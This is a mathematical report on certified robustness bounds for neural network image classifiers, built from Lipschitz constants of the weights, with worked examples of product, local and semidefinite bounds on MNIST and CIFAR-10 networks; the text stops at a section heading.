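# Robustness bounds computed from a neural network's weights, and why they become trivial in deep networks

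## What a robustness bound from the weights says

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Changes far too small for a person to notice can make many trained networks switch to a wrong class. A robustness bound is a proof that no change to a given input smaller than a radius r alters the network's decision. In the bounds described here, r is calculated from the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and from how strongly the network prefers its chosen class at that input.

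*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool classifiers. The same paper multiplied together a bound for each layer to limit how much any change could grow as it passed through the network. Between 2013 and 2018, bounds of this kind gave usable numbers for networks with one hidden layer but almost none for deep networks, where they were still correct but guaranteed robustness only to changes too small to matter.

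### The network and its parts

A classifier is a function f that maps an input x, a list of d numbers, to K scores, one for each class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so d is 784 and K is 10.

A feedforward network computes these scores in layers of units. In the standard definition (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*), each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The usual activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 or 0, so it never enlarges the difference between two numbers. A layer's weights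 form a weight matrix W with one row per unit, and the layer computes Wx + b before it applies the ReLU.

A matrix can stretch some directions more than others. The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples any change along the first coordinate and preserves any change along the second, so it turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that reaches out to 3. This greatest stretch is the spectral norm of W, which equals its largest singular value. If x moves by a distance ε, then Wx + b moves by at most 3ε, wherever x started, because the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

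Papers differ in how they count layers. Szegedy and colleagues use "two layer" for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs. Many other papers use the phrase for a network with one hidden layer, because it has two weight matrices. In this report, the number of layers always means the number of hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer has two weight matrices, a network with two hidden layers has three, and a linear classifier has one weight matrix and no hidden layers.

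### The distance between an attack and a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x that changes the classifier's decision. The size of the smallest such change is the minimum adversarial distance at x. Finding it means minimising the size of δ over all changes that make some other class score at least as high as the current class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that this problem is typically non-convex and therefore intractable. For ReLU networks, even deciding whether any change up to a given size alters the decision is NP-complete, a result of Katz and colleagues cited by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

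The minimum adversarial distance can still be bounded from both sides. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the network's prediction. If it finds one of size 1.6, the minimum adversarial distance is at most 1.6, and a better search might find a smaller one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below some size, called the certified radius, changes the prediction, so the minimum adversarial distance is at least that radius.

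A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, because the attack may have missed an adversarial perturbation. Nor does a tiny certified radius prove that the network is fragile, since the proof may be weak. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large values of their own layer bounds do not imply that adversarial perturbations exist, although small values rule them out. A certificate also does not show that the network's decision is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the network misclassifies x, the certificate only guarantees that it also misclassifies everything within the radius.

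The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it, so a radius is meaningful only if its norm is stated. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The per-pixel or maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A change of 0.1 to one pixel has size 0.1 in both norms. A change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image still has per-pixel size 0.1, but its Euclidean size is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

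Each norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a perturbation can change a weighted sum. The dual norm of a weight vector w is the largest value w·δ can take when the perturbation δ has norm at most 1. Under the Euclidean norm, the best δ points along w and gives ‖w‖₂, so the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Under the per-pixel norm, the best δ moves every coordinate by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. For δ of any size, Hölder's inequality states that w·δ is at most the dual norm of w times the norm of δ.

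### Margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose the classifier picks class c at x, and let j be any other class. Write the gap between their scores as

g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

The margin at x is the smallest of these gaps, the score of the predicted class minus the score of its nearest rival. A Lipschitz constant of g_j is a number L_j that limits how fast the gap can change:

|g_j(x + δ) − g_j(x)| ≤ L_j ‖δ‖.

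The constant is global if the inequality holds for all inputs, and local if it holds only within a ball around one input. For a smooth function, the smallest valid constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to ReLU networks, which have kinks, by using one-sided slopes.

The central formula now takes two lines. For class j to overtake class c, the gap must fall from g_j(x) to zero, a drop of g_j(x). A perturbation δ can lower it by at most L_j ‖δ‖, so ‖δ‖ must be at least g_j(x)/L_j. Since any rival might be the one to overtake,

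certified radius = the minimum over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / L_j.

If the same constant L holds for every rival class, the bound is the margin divided by L. Weng and colleagues picture the gap as a curve inside a double cone with its tip at x and sides of slope ±L, so the curve cannot reach zero before the cone's lower side does.

When each competing class has its own Lipschitz constant, the class with the closest score may not be the one that determines the radius. For example, a gap of 10 with a constant of 5 gives a radius of 2, while a gap of 12 with a constant of 8 gives only 1.5. A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged.

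For a linear classifier, the formula is exact. Each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, so the gap between the scores for classes c and j is also a weighted sum plus a bias, with weight vector w_c − w_j. The gap's Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of that vector. Suppose there are only two classes, the weight difference is (3, 4), and the margin is 10.

Under the Euclidean norm, the constant is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the radius is 10/5 = 2. The perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) has length 2 and changes the gap by 3 × (−1.2) + 4 × (−1.6) = −10, which makes the two scores equal. Under the per-pixel norm, the constant is 3 + 4 = 7 and the radius is 10/7, about 1.43. Lowering both coordinates by 10/7 also reduces the gap to zero. In both cases, the certified radius equals the size of the smallest perturbation that removes the gap. Hein and Andriushchenko state this equality for any number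 of classes, taking the minimum over the rival classes. The equality assumes that the input can move freely. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the true distance can be larger.

### Where the √2 comes from

Many methods do not bound each gap separately. They supply one constant L_f for the whole list of scores, so that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L_f ‖δ‖₂. To use it, note that the gap between classes c and j is the inner product of the score list with a vector that holds +1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. That vector has length √(1 + 1) = √2, so the gap can change by at most √2 · L_f · ‖δ‖₂. This gives the form in which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) state the certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*:

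certified radius = margin / (√2 · L_f).

The factor comes from the smallest change in the scores that closes the gap. A margin of 10 disappears if the top score falls by 5 and the rival rises by 5, which moves the score list a distance of only √50, about 7.07. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general factor 2^(1 − 1/p) when the p-norm is used for both inputs and scores. The factor is 2 for the maximum norm, under which two scores can each move by the full allowance in opposite directions.

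The factor of √2 makes the certified radius smaller than the true distance for some networks but not for others. The weight difference (3, 4) can arise from score weights (3, 4) and (0, 0). Their matrix has spectral norm 5, so the formula gives a certified radius of 10/(5√2), about 1.41, although the true distance is 2. The same difference arises from (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), whose matrix has spectral norm √12.5, about 3.54. The certified radius is then 10/(√2 × √12.5), which is exactly 2. The two classifiers make the same decision at every input and differ only in how the weight difference is split between the two scores.

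Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version without this loss for networks that end in a weight matrix. They multiply the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last matrix by ‖w_c − w_j‖₂, the length of the difference between rows c and j of that matrix. For both linear classifiers above, this gives 2.

### What "from the weights alone" means

A weight-based bound uses a global Lipschitz constant, which is computed from the weights alone, once per network. The only other quantity needed is the input's margin (or its gap to each rival class, if the constants differ between rivals), which comes from the outputs the network produces when it classifies the input. Certifying an input therefore takes one ordinary evaluation of the network and one or more divisions.

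Using only the weights makes the bound fast to compute but less accurate. Two images with the same score gaps receive the same certified radius, even if the scores hardly vary around one and vary steeply around the other. A bound that also depends on how the network behaves near x can give them different radii. It uses a local constant, valid within a ball of radius R around x, and certifies the smaller of R and the margin divided by that constant. The cap at R is needed because the local constant is not guaranteed to hold outside the ball.

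Hein and Andriushchenko, whose guarantee for one hidden layer has this local form, explain why it should give a better bound than the global constant. The output of an ideal robust classifier barely changes over large regions, then changes sharply between classes. These transitions alone determine the global Lipschitz constant, which then weakens the bound at every input, including those far from any transition. However, a local certificate needs a fresh computation for each input and a proven upper bound on the local constant. Weng and colleagues estimate the local constant by sampling gradients near x. This works on large networks, but sampling can miss the steepest point, so the estimate does not certify robustness.

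Biases affect a network's margins but not its Lipschitz constants. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used this fact to show that a certified network can fail when run in floating point. He added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled its effect at the output. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same and the margins barely moved, but the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic grew by about six orders of magnitude. Of 9,549 test images certified at Euclidean radius 0.3, a search found 24 for which the program classified another image within that radius differently. The same search found none on the original network. Certificates of this kind therefore assume exact arithmetic, though on ordinary networks rounding undermines them only at radii of no practical interest.

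### When a bound is trivial

A bound that is true but useless is called trivial or vacuous. One test is to compare the certified radius with the resolution of the data. Image files usually store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on the 0-to-1 scale the smallest change to an image is one grey level in one pixel, 1/255 or about 0.0039. That change has the same size in the Euclidean and the per-pixel norm. A certified radius below 1/255 therefore covers no stored image except x itself. Tsuzuku and colleagues raised this objection to earlier global bounds, whose radii fell below the usual discretisation of images even for small networks.

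The other test compares the certified radius with the distance at which an attack succeeds. The minimum adversarial distance lies between the two, so they give a good estimate of it when they are close. If the attack needs eighty times the certified radius, the network could be fragile or fairly robust, and we can't tell which from the bound. For a network trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap into three estimated factors, 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82, which multiply to about 82. The largest is the ratio of the constant they computed from the layers to their estimate of the network's true global constant. Some of the remaining gap may come from the attack, which may not have found the shortest perturbation.

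A certified radius can be larger than one grey level and still be far smaller than the distortion in a successful attack. Szegedy and colleagues fooled their MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units using an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), which is 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6, in the Euclidean norm. A certified radius of 0.02 would be five times one grey level but little more than 1% of that distance.

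Over a whole test set, the certified error at a chosen radius is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies or that the bound fails to certify. An accurate network can have a certified error near 100%, in which case the bound gives no useful assurance of the network's robustness at that radius.

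## One hidden layer under Euclidean perturbations

A linear classifier's score gap has the same slope everywhere, so its certified radius is exact. Hidden units make the slope vary between inputs, so we have to base a certificate on the steepest slope we cannot rule out. With a single hidden layer, we can trace each step of that assumption and see how much it shrinks the certified radius.

Let U be the first weight matrix, with one row u_r for each hidden unit r, and let w_j be the row of the second matrix that produces the score of class j. The activation function σ acts on each unit separately. The gap between the predicted class c and a rival j is then

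g(x) = v · σ(Ux + b) + a, where v = w_c − w_j,

and b and a collect the biases. All norms below are Euclidean, and ‖U‖ is the spectral norm of U.

### The product bound, line by line

Write h(x) = σ(Ux + b) for the list of hidden outputs, and move the input by δ.

1. g(x + δ) − g(x) = v · (h(x + δ) − h(x))
2. |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ‖v‖ ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖
3. |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ‖v‖ ‖Uδ‖
4. |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ‖v‖ ‖U‖ ‖δ‖

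Line 1 is an equality because the bias a cancels. Line 2 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. It is an equality when the change in the hidden outputs is parallel to v. Line 3 holds because the slope of σ is between 0 and 1, so no unit's output changes by more than its input does. For ReLU units, it is an equality when every unit whose input changes is on before and after the change. Line 4 follows from the definition of the spectral norm and is an equality when δ points in the direction that U stretches most.

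The Lipschitz constant of the gap is therefore at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ ‖U‖, and dividing g(x) by this number gives a certified radius against class j. This is the product bound for one hidden layer, named for multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Hein and Andriushchenko wrote out the same inequalities in 2017, following the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, to compare this bound with their own.

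Each inequality can be an equality on its own, but the product equals the true constant only if they can all be equalities at once. This requires v to lie along the output direction in which U stretches inputs most, and every hidden unit with a nonzero weight in v to be fully on at the same time. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state that equality with any number of layers requires the activation slopes to map the leading singular vector of each matrix onto that of the next. A layer of activations can only scale units individually, so it has limited ability to align two vectors.

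A network with one input and two hidden units shows the loss:

g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) − 0.5.

Below x = 0 both units are off and the gap is −0.5. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, and the gap rises with slope 1. Above 1 both units are on, their slopes cancel, and the gap stays at 0.5, so the margin at x = 3 is 0.5. The gap reaches zero at x = 0.5, so the minimum adversarial distance from x = 3 is 2.5.

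Here U is the column (1, 1), with spectral norm √2, and v is (1, −1), with length √2. The product bound gives a constant of 2 and a certified radius of 0.25, one-tenth of the true distance. The steepest slope is 1, on the ramp between 0 and 1. The second unit is off there, which loosens the bound by a factor of √2 in line 3. The hidden outputs also change in the direction (1, 0), at 45 degrees to v, which loosens the bound by another factor of √2 in line 2.

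### Maximising over activation patterns

The product bound separates v from U before it considers what the hidden units do. A sharper bound keeps them together. Wherever the gap has a gradient, that gradient is

∇g(y) = Σ_r s_r v_r u_r,

where s_r is the slope of unit r at the input y. The list of slopes is the activation pattern at y, and for ReLU units it records which are on (1) and which are off (0). The true Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over all patterns that some input produces. Working out which patterns those are is difficult, but we can get an upper bound by allowing every pattern:

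L = the maximum, over all choices of s_r in {0, 1}, of ‖Σ_r s_r v_r u_r‖.

This never exceeds the product bound, because the sum is the transpose of U applied to a copy of v with some entries set to zero. Zeroing entries cannot lengthen v, and the transpose cannot stretch the result by more than a factor of ‖U‖. The same maximum covers smooth activations with slopes between 0 and 1, because the norm is a convex function of the slopes and so reaches its largest value when each slope is 0 or 1.

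For the ramp, the expression is |s₁ − s₂|, which equals 1 when exactly one unit is on and 0 otherwise. Its maximum is 1, so the constant falls from 2 to 1 and the certified radius doubles to 0.5. The second unit is never on alone, since it turns on after the first. Including this impossible pattern doesn't change the maximum here, because the pattern with only the first unit on gives the same value, but in other networks an impossible pattern can determine the maximum.

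The maximum is hard to compute because the number of patterns doubles with each hidden unit. Scaman and Virmaux tried every pattern for layers of up to about 20 units, or roughly a million patterns. For 1,024 units, the number of patterns has 309 digits. They also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. For larger layers they used gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the best value wherever they could check it. But gradient ascent can stop below the maximum, and a constant that is too small does not guarantee robustness. A semidefinite program, which is a convex optimisation over matrices, can instead bound such a maximum from above.

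In the example, a bound that uses only the weights and the margin cannot certify a radius above 0.5 at x = 3, even with unlimited computing power. The input x = 1 has the same margin of 0.5, so the bound must give both inputs the same radius. A radius above 0.5 would be false at x = 1, where a move of 0.5 changes the decision.

### A constant for the neighbourhood of the input

Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this limit by letting the constant depend on x. Their Theorem 2.1 applies to any classifier with continuously differentiable scores, and to other norms as well as the Euclidean one.

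The proof follows the gap along the straight line from x to x + δ. The total change is the integral of the slope along that line, and by Cauchy–Schwarz (Hölder's inequality for other norms) the gap can drop by at most ‖δ‖ times the average gradient norm on the line. Class j overtakes class c only if the drop is at least g_j(x). Any perturbation that achieves this must satisfy

‖δ‖ ≥ g_j(x) / (average of ‖∇g_j‖ between x and x + δ).

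The average depends on δ, which we don't know in advance. The theorem therefore replaces it with the largest gradient norm in a ball of radius R around x, which caps the guarantee at R:

certified radius = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / M_j(R) },

where M_j(R) is the largest value of ‖∇g_j(y)‖ for y within distance R of x.

The certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius R. A larger ball raises this limit but may include steeper parts of the gap. As R grows, the first term in the braces rises while the second falls or stays level, so the best R is where they cross, and a binary search can find it.

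The ramp has kinks, which the original theorem excludes, but Weng and colleagues' extension to ReLU networks covers it. For any R below 2, the ball around x = 3 stays to the right of x = 1, where the gap is flat, so only the cap R limits the guarantee. Once R exceeds 2, the ball includes part of the ramp, the largest slope jumps to 1, and the second term drops to 0.5. The theorem therefore certifies every radius below 2. That limit is four times what any global constant can give and eight times what the product bound gives.

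The missing 0.5 comes from using the largest slope instead of the average. From x = 3 to x = 0.5, the gap is flat for a distance of 2 and has slope 1 for the last 0.5. Its average slope is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, and dividing 0.5 by 0.2 gives the exact distance of 2.5.

### The sum over pairs of hidden units

The theorem still needs a proven upper limit on the gradient norm in the ball. Proposition 2.2 of Hein and Andriushchenko supplies one for a single hidden layer whose activation has a continuous slope that never decreases as its input rises. Squaring the gradient formula turns it into a sum over pairs of hidden units:

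‖∇g(y)‖² = Σ_r Σ_m β_rm s_r(y) s_m(y), where β_rm = v_r v_m (u_r · u_m).

When β_rm is positive, units r and m reinforce each other's effect on the gradient. When it is negative, they partly cancel.

Inside the ball, the input to unit r differs from its value at x by at most R‖u_r‖, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Its slope must therefore lie between the slopes at the two ends of that range, s_r⁻ and s_r⁺. Using the upper slopes wherever β_rm is positive and the lower slopes wherever it is negative gives

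M(R) ≤ [ Σ_r Σ_m ( max(β_rm, 0) s_r⁺ s_m⁺ + min(β_rm, 0) s_r⁻ s_m⁻ ) ]^(1/2).

This bound depends on the weights, which determine β_rm and ‖u_r‖, and on the input, which determines where each unit sits on its activation curve. If a unit is off throughout the ball, its terms vanish. If two opposing units are both on throughout the ball, the bound can count their full cancellation. The product and activation-pattern bounds cannot do either, because they must hold for inputs anywhere. The formula for the bound on the slope increases with R, since a larger ball raises the upper slopes and lowers the lower ones, although the paper describes the bound as decreasing. The margin divided by the bound does decrease, which is why the binary search works.

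The ReLU's slope jumps at zero, but the argument above requires only that the slope never decreases. On the ramp, β is 1 for each unit paired with itself and −1 for the two mixed pairs. For R below 2, all the slopes are 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the formula recovers the radius of 2. Just beyond R = 2, the second unit may be off at one edge of the ball, so the negative terms disappear and the formula gives √2. This exceeds the steepest slope, which is 1, because the sum counts the same unit as on in one term and off in another.

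In larger balls, this inconsistency can make the pairwise sum worse than the product bound. Take three hidden units with weight rows (1, 0), (1/2, √3/2) and (1/2, −√3/2), and let v be (1, 1, 1). If the ball is large enough that each unit can be either on or off, the pairwise sum gives √5, about 2.24, and the product bound gives √3 × √1.5, about 2.12, while the maximum over activation patterns is 2. The pairwise sum is therefore useful mainly when the ball is small enough to fix the state of many units. It also covers only one hidden layer, and the computation needed to extend it grows rapidly with depth.

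### What the local bound gained on trained networks

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the product bound with their local bound on networks with 1,024 hidden units, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The activation was the softplus function log(1 + e^(10t))/10, a smooth approximation to the ReLU whose slope rises from 0.5 at t = 0 to above 0.99 at t = 0.5.

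They trained networks with four kinds of regularisation, meaning measures that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. One had none. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights. The fourth, their own Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, penalises steep score gaps at the training images. For each network they divided the product-bound guarantee by the local guarantee and averaged the ratio over the test images:

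| Regularisation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global constant gave the weaker guarantee in all eight cases, as little as 0.13 times the local one. The paper concludes that the global approach is "much too rough" for meaningful guarantees. This conclusion fits the CIFAR-10 results, but it fits less well for the MNIST networks trained with weight decay or no regularisation. On those networks the global bound gave more than two-thirds of the local radius, so if the local guarantee is useful there, the global one has some use too.

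These ratios compare two lower bounds, so the paper also measures the distance at which an attack succeeds. The attack approximates the scores near x by linear functions and finds the smallest change that would close the gap while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Since the approximation is imperfect, a binary search then adjusts the change until it reaches the decision boundary. The paper plots the average attack distances and local guarantees for the neural networks and describes them as "not too far away" from each other. On one MNIST image of a 1, the attack needed a perturbation of 1.1 for the dropout network, 1.2 for weight decay and 2.6 for Cross-Lipschitz regularisation.

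The apparent size of the remaining gap depends on the attack. Weng and colleagues attacked softplus networks of the same width that they had trained themselves. A strong attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded with average Euclidean distances of 1.113 on MNIST and 0.253 on CIFAR-10. Another attack, designed to keep per-pixel changes small, produced Euclidean distances of 3.564 and 0.885. The same guarantee would therefore seem more than three times looser when compared with the second attack than with the first.

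A local constant doesn't ensure a tight certificate either. Hein and Andriushchenko also applied their theorem to kernel classifiers, which score an image by its similarity to each training image. On MNIST with standard regularisation, the average guarantee for these classifiers was 0.058, while the average attack distance was 1.91, about 33 times larger. They report stronger guarantees for the neural networks and think the kernel result is mostly due to a loose bound on the slope, since they bounded each term of a long sum separately.

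### Training for smaller slopes

Ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high score for the correct class relative to the others, already widens the score gaps. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation adds a penalty on the slopes:

Ω(f) = (1 / nK²) Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖²,

where i runs over the n training images and l and m over the K classes. Training minimises the average loss plus λΩ(f), and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only differences between gradients matter. If we add the same function to every score, the decisions, the loss and the penalty all stay the same, whereas a penalty on each score's own slope would punish a shared slope that has no effect on robustness.

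The penalty measures slopes at the training images, while the certificate depends on the steepest slope in a ball around a test image, which need not fall when the penalty does. On MNIST, Hein and Andriushchenko found that the regulariser improved both the guarantees and the attack distances, with similar or better test error. The ratio of 0.21 shows that the product bound would have captured less of this improvement. A likely reason is that the penalty flattens the gaps near the data without reducing the weight matrices as much, but the ratios alone cannot confirm that.

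On CIFAR-10, when the training set also included shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the regulariser did well on test error and attack distance, but its guarantees were not significantly better. The authors suspected this was because the simple network had poor overall accuracy. Adversarial training, in which attacked images made up half of each training batch, improved guarantees and attack distances on both datasets.

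Robustness against an attack and a provable guarantee can move in opposite directions, most clearly in the kernel classifiers. Compared with standard regularisation, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty raised the average attack distance on MNIST from 1.91 to 3.12 but lowered the average guarantee from 0.058 to 0.045. Test error barely changed, from 1.48% to 1.44%.

Hein and Andriushchenko also tried the regulariser on a 32-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. On CIFAR-10, their attack had to make changes two to three times as large as under weight decay or dropout. Test accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. They had no certificate for a network this deep, so they showed greater robustness only against their own attack.

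### The inference to deep networks

Since the global constant already lost so much with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko called it "obvious" that for deep networks its guarantees would be "too coarse to be useful". They did not test this. All eight ratios come from networks with the same number of layers, so they don't show how this loss changes with depth. A reviewer for the 2017 NIPS conference found the proof of the theorem correct but criticised the experiments for using very simple models on small datasets.

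Later measurements nevertheless agreed with the prediction. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that guarantees computed from the layers' norms were close to zero for deeper networks. They also developed local bounds for such networks, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gave a method for computing the local Lipschitz constant exactly.

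## One hidden layer under per-pixel perturbations

Studies of adversarial perturbations often let the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. In an image with d pixels, these changes can have a Euclidean length of up to ε√d, which is much larger than ε. A Euclidean certificate covers them all only if its radius is at least that large.

### The cost of changing norms

A perturbation that changes each of d pixels by ε has Euclidean length ε√d. A Euclidean certificate therefore covers every per-pixel change up to ε only if its radius is at least ε√d. The factor √d is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. For ε = 0.1, a common choice on MNIST, the Euclidean radius must be at least 2.8.

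A Euclidean ball of that size also contains changes that the per-pixel attacker cannot make, such as turning seven pixels from black to white. On the softplus networks that Weng and colleagues attacked, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed images by an average Euclidean distance of only 1.113. For an image with that attack distance, a Euclidean bound certifies a per-pixel radius of at most 1.113/28, or about 0.04, even if the image is robust to per-pixel changes of 0.1.

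With U and v as in the previous section, converting the product bound gives

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ε √d ‖U‖ ‖v‖.

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) calls this the spectral bound. The paper's Frobenius bound replaces ‖U‖ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of U. This norm is easier to control during training, because weight decay penalises the same sum of squares, but it is never smaller than the spectral norm. For a 500 × 784 matrix, it can be up to √500 (about 22) times as large.

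The conversion is less accurate when the slope is concentrated on a few pixels. For a linear score gap with weight vector w, the true per-pixel constant is ‖w‖₁, while the converted constant is √d ‖w‖₂. The two are equal if all the weights have the same absolute value. If only 49 of 784 pixels have nonzero weights, all of equal size, the converted constant is four times too large. With a single nonzero weight, it is 28 times too large.

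A network with two pixels and two hidden units shows the same loss:

g(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) + a.

If both units are on, the gradient is (2, 0). If only one is on, it is (1, 1) or (1, −1). The absolute values of the entries sum to 2 in each case, so the true per-pixel constant is 2. ‖U‖ and ‖v‖ are both √2, so their product is 2, which is also the exact Euclidean constant. Converting this to a per-pixel bound multiplies it by √2, which gives 2.83. The Frobenius norm of U is 2, so the Frobenius bound gives 4.

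### Bounding the gradient directly

Raghunathan and colleagues avoid the conversion by bounding the gradient in the dual norm, the sum of its absolute entries. Hein and Andriushchenko's argument along the line from x to x + δ then gives

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − ε · max ‖∇g(y)‖₁,

where the maximum covers every y that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel.

A small gradient at x does not guarantee robustness. Some defences made the gradient small at the training images, but the scores curved sharply a short distance away, and stronger attacks still succeeded.

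The gradient is again Σ_r s_r v_r u_r, where s_r is the slope of hidden unit r. As in the maximum over activation patterns, Raghunathan and colleagues let each s_r take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces that combination. By the definition of the dual norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries is then at most

L = max over s_r in [0, 1] and t_i in [−1, 1] of Σ_r Σ_i s_r v_r U_ri t_i.

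Here t_i is the movement of pixel i as a fraction of ε. The image x no longer appears in the formula. The bound certifies x against a rival class j if g_j(x) is greater than εL_j. For sigmoid units, whose slopes never exceed 1/4, the constant is a quarter as large.

If we fix the slopes, the best t_i is always 1 or −1. If we fix the pixel movements, we do best to turn on every unit that makes a positive contribution and turn off the rest. Alternating between these two steps quickly finds a large value but, like gradient ascent, can stop below the maximum.

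This problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the greatest total weight. In both, we give each item one of two values to maximise a weighted sum over pairs. Here the items are the pixels and hidden units, and the weight of a pair is v_r U_ri. Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that a semidefinite program approximates MAXCUT well, and Raghunathan and colleagues adapted their approach.

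### From signs to unit vectors

The adaptation starts by putting all the variables on the same scale. Writing s_r = (1 + q_r)/2 makes each q_r run from −1 to 1. We then collect the constant 1, the pixel movements t and the numbers q in one vector y. With m hidden units, y has D = 1 + d + m entries, or 1,285 for MNIST and 500 hidden units. The double sum becomes

¼ Σ_a Σ_b M_ab y_a y_b,

where M is a symmetric matrix built from the weights.

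Now replace each product y_a y_b with an entry P_ab of a matrix P. The sum is linear in P, which makes it easy to maximise over a convex set. A matrix that comes from a vector y has no negative eigenvalues, its diagonal entries are at most 1, and its rank is one. The rank condition is the only one that makes the set non-convex, so the relaxation drops it:

L_SDP = ¼ · max Σ_a Σ_b M_ab P_ab, over all P with no negative eigenvalues and P_aa ≤ 1.

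Every choice of slopes and pixel movements still corresponds to an allowed P, so L_SDP is at least L and gives a valid certificate. Unlike the original problem, the semidefinite program has no suboptimal local maxima where a solver could get stuck.

Geometrically, the relaxation replaces each of the D signs, +1 or −1, with a vector of length at most 1, and each product of two signs with the inner product of their vectors. The entries of P are these inner products.

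In the two-pixel example, let e be the vector that replaces the constant 1, and let a and b replace the signs of the two hidden units. Once we choose the best vectors for the pixels, the objective is

½ (‖2e + a + b‖ + ‖a − b‖).

If a and b can only be e or −e, the largest value is 2, the true constant. If they can instead point 45 degrees to either side of e, the value rises to 1 + √2, about 2.41, which is the maximum of the semidefinite program.

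| Method | Constant | Per-pixel radius at margin 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frobenius bound | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Spectral bound | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | 0.41 |
| All activation patterns | 2.00 | 0.50 |

### One program for each pair of classes

The matrix M contains only weights, so we solve the program once for each pair of classes and reuse the result for every image. Ten classes form 45 pairs. On networks with 500 hidden units, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 10 minutes per pair, so all 45 took around 8 hours per network.

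Solving these programs at every training step would be far too slow. The dual form of the program removes the need to do so. Choose any nonnegative numbers c₁, …, c_D, and let μ(A) be the largest eigenvalue of a matrix A, or zero if all its eigenvalues are negative. Every allowed P satisfies

Σ_a Σ_b M_ab P_ab ≤ D · μ(M − diag(c)) + Σ_a c_a.

This follows from splitting M into M − diag(c) and diag(c). The first part contributes at most its largest eigenvalue times the sum of P's diagonal entries, and that sum is at most D. The second part contributes at most Σ_a c_a, because no diagonal entry of P exceeds 1.

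The best c makes the right-hand side equal to the maximum of the original program, but any other c also gives a valid bound. Training can therefore adjust c together with the weights, minimising the classification loss plus a penalty proportional to the right-hand side for each pair of classes. Each step needs only the leading eigenvectors of the matrices M − diag(c), which standard methods find quickly. To save more time, Raghunathan and colleagues picked one class at random at each step and updated only the nine pairs that included it. The values of c at the end of training gave certificates almost as good as those from solving the programs fully.

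### Five networks at ε = 0.1

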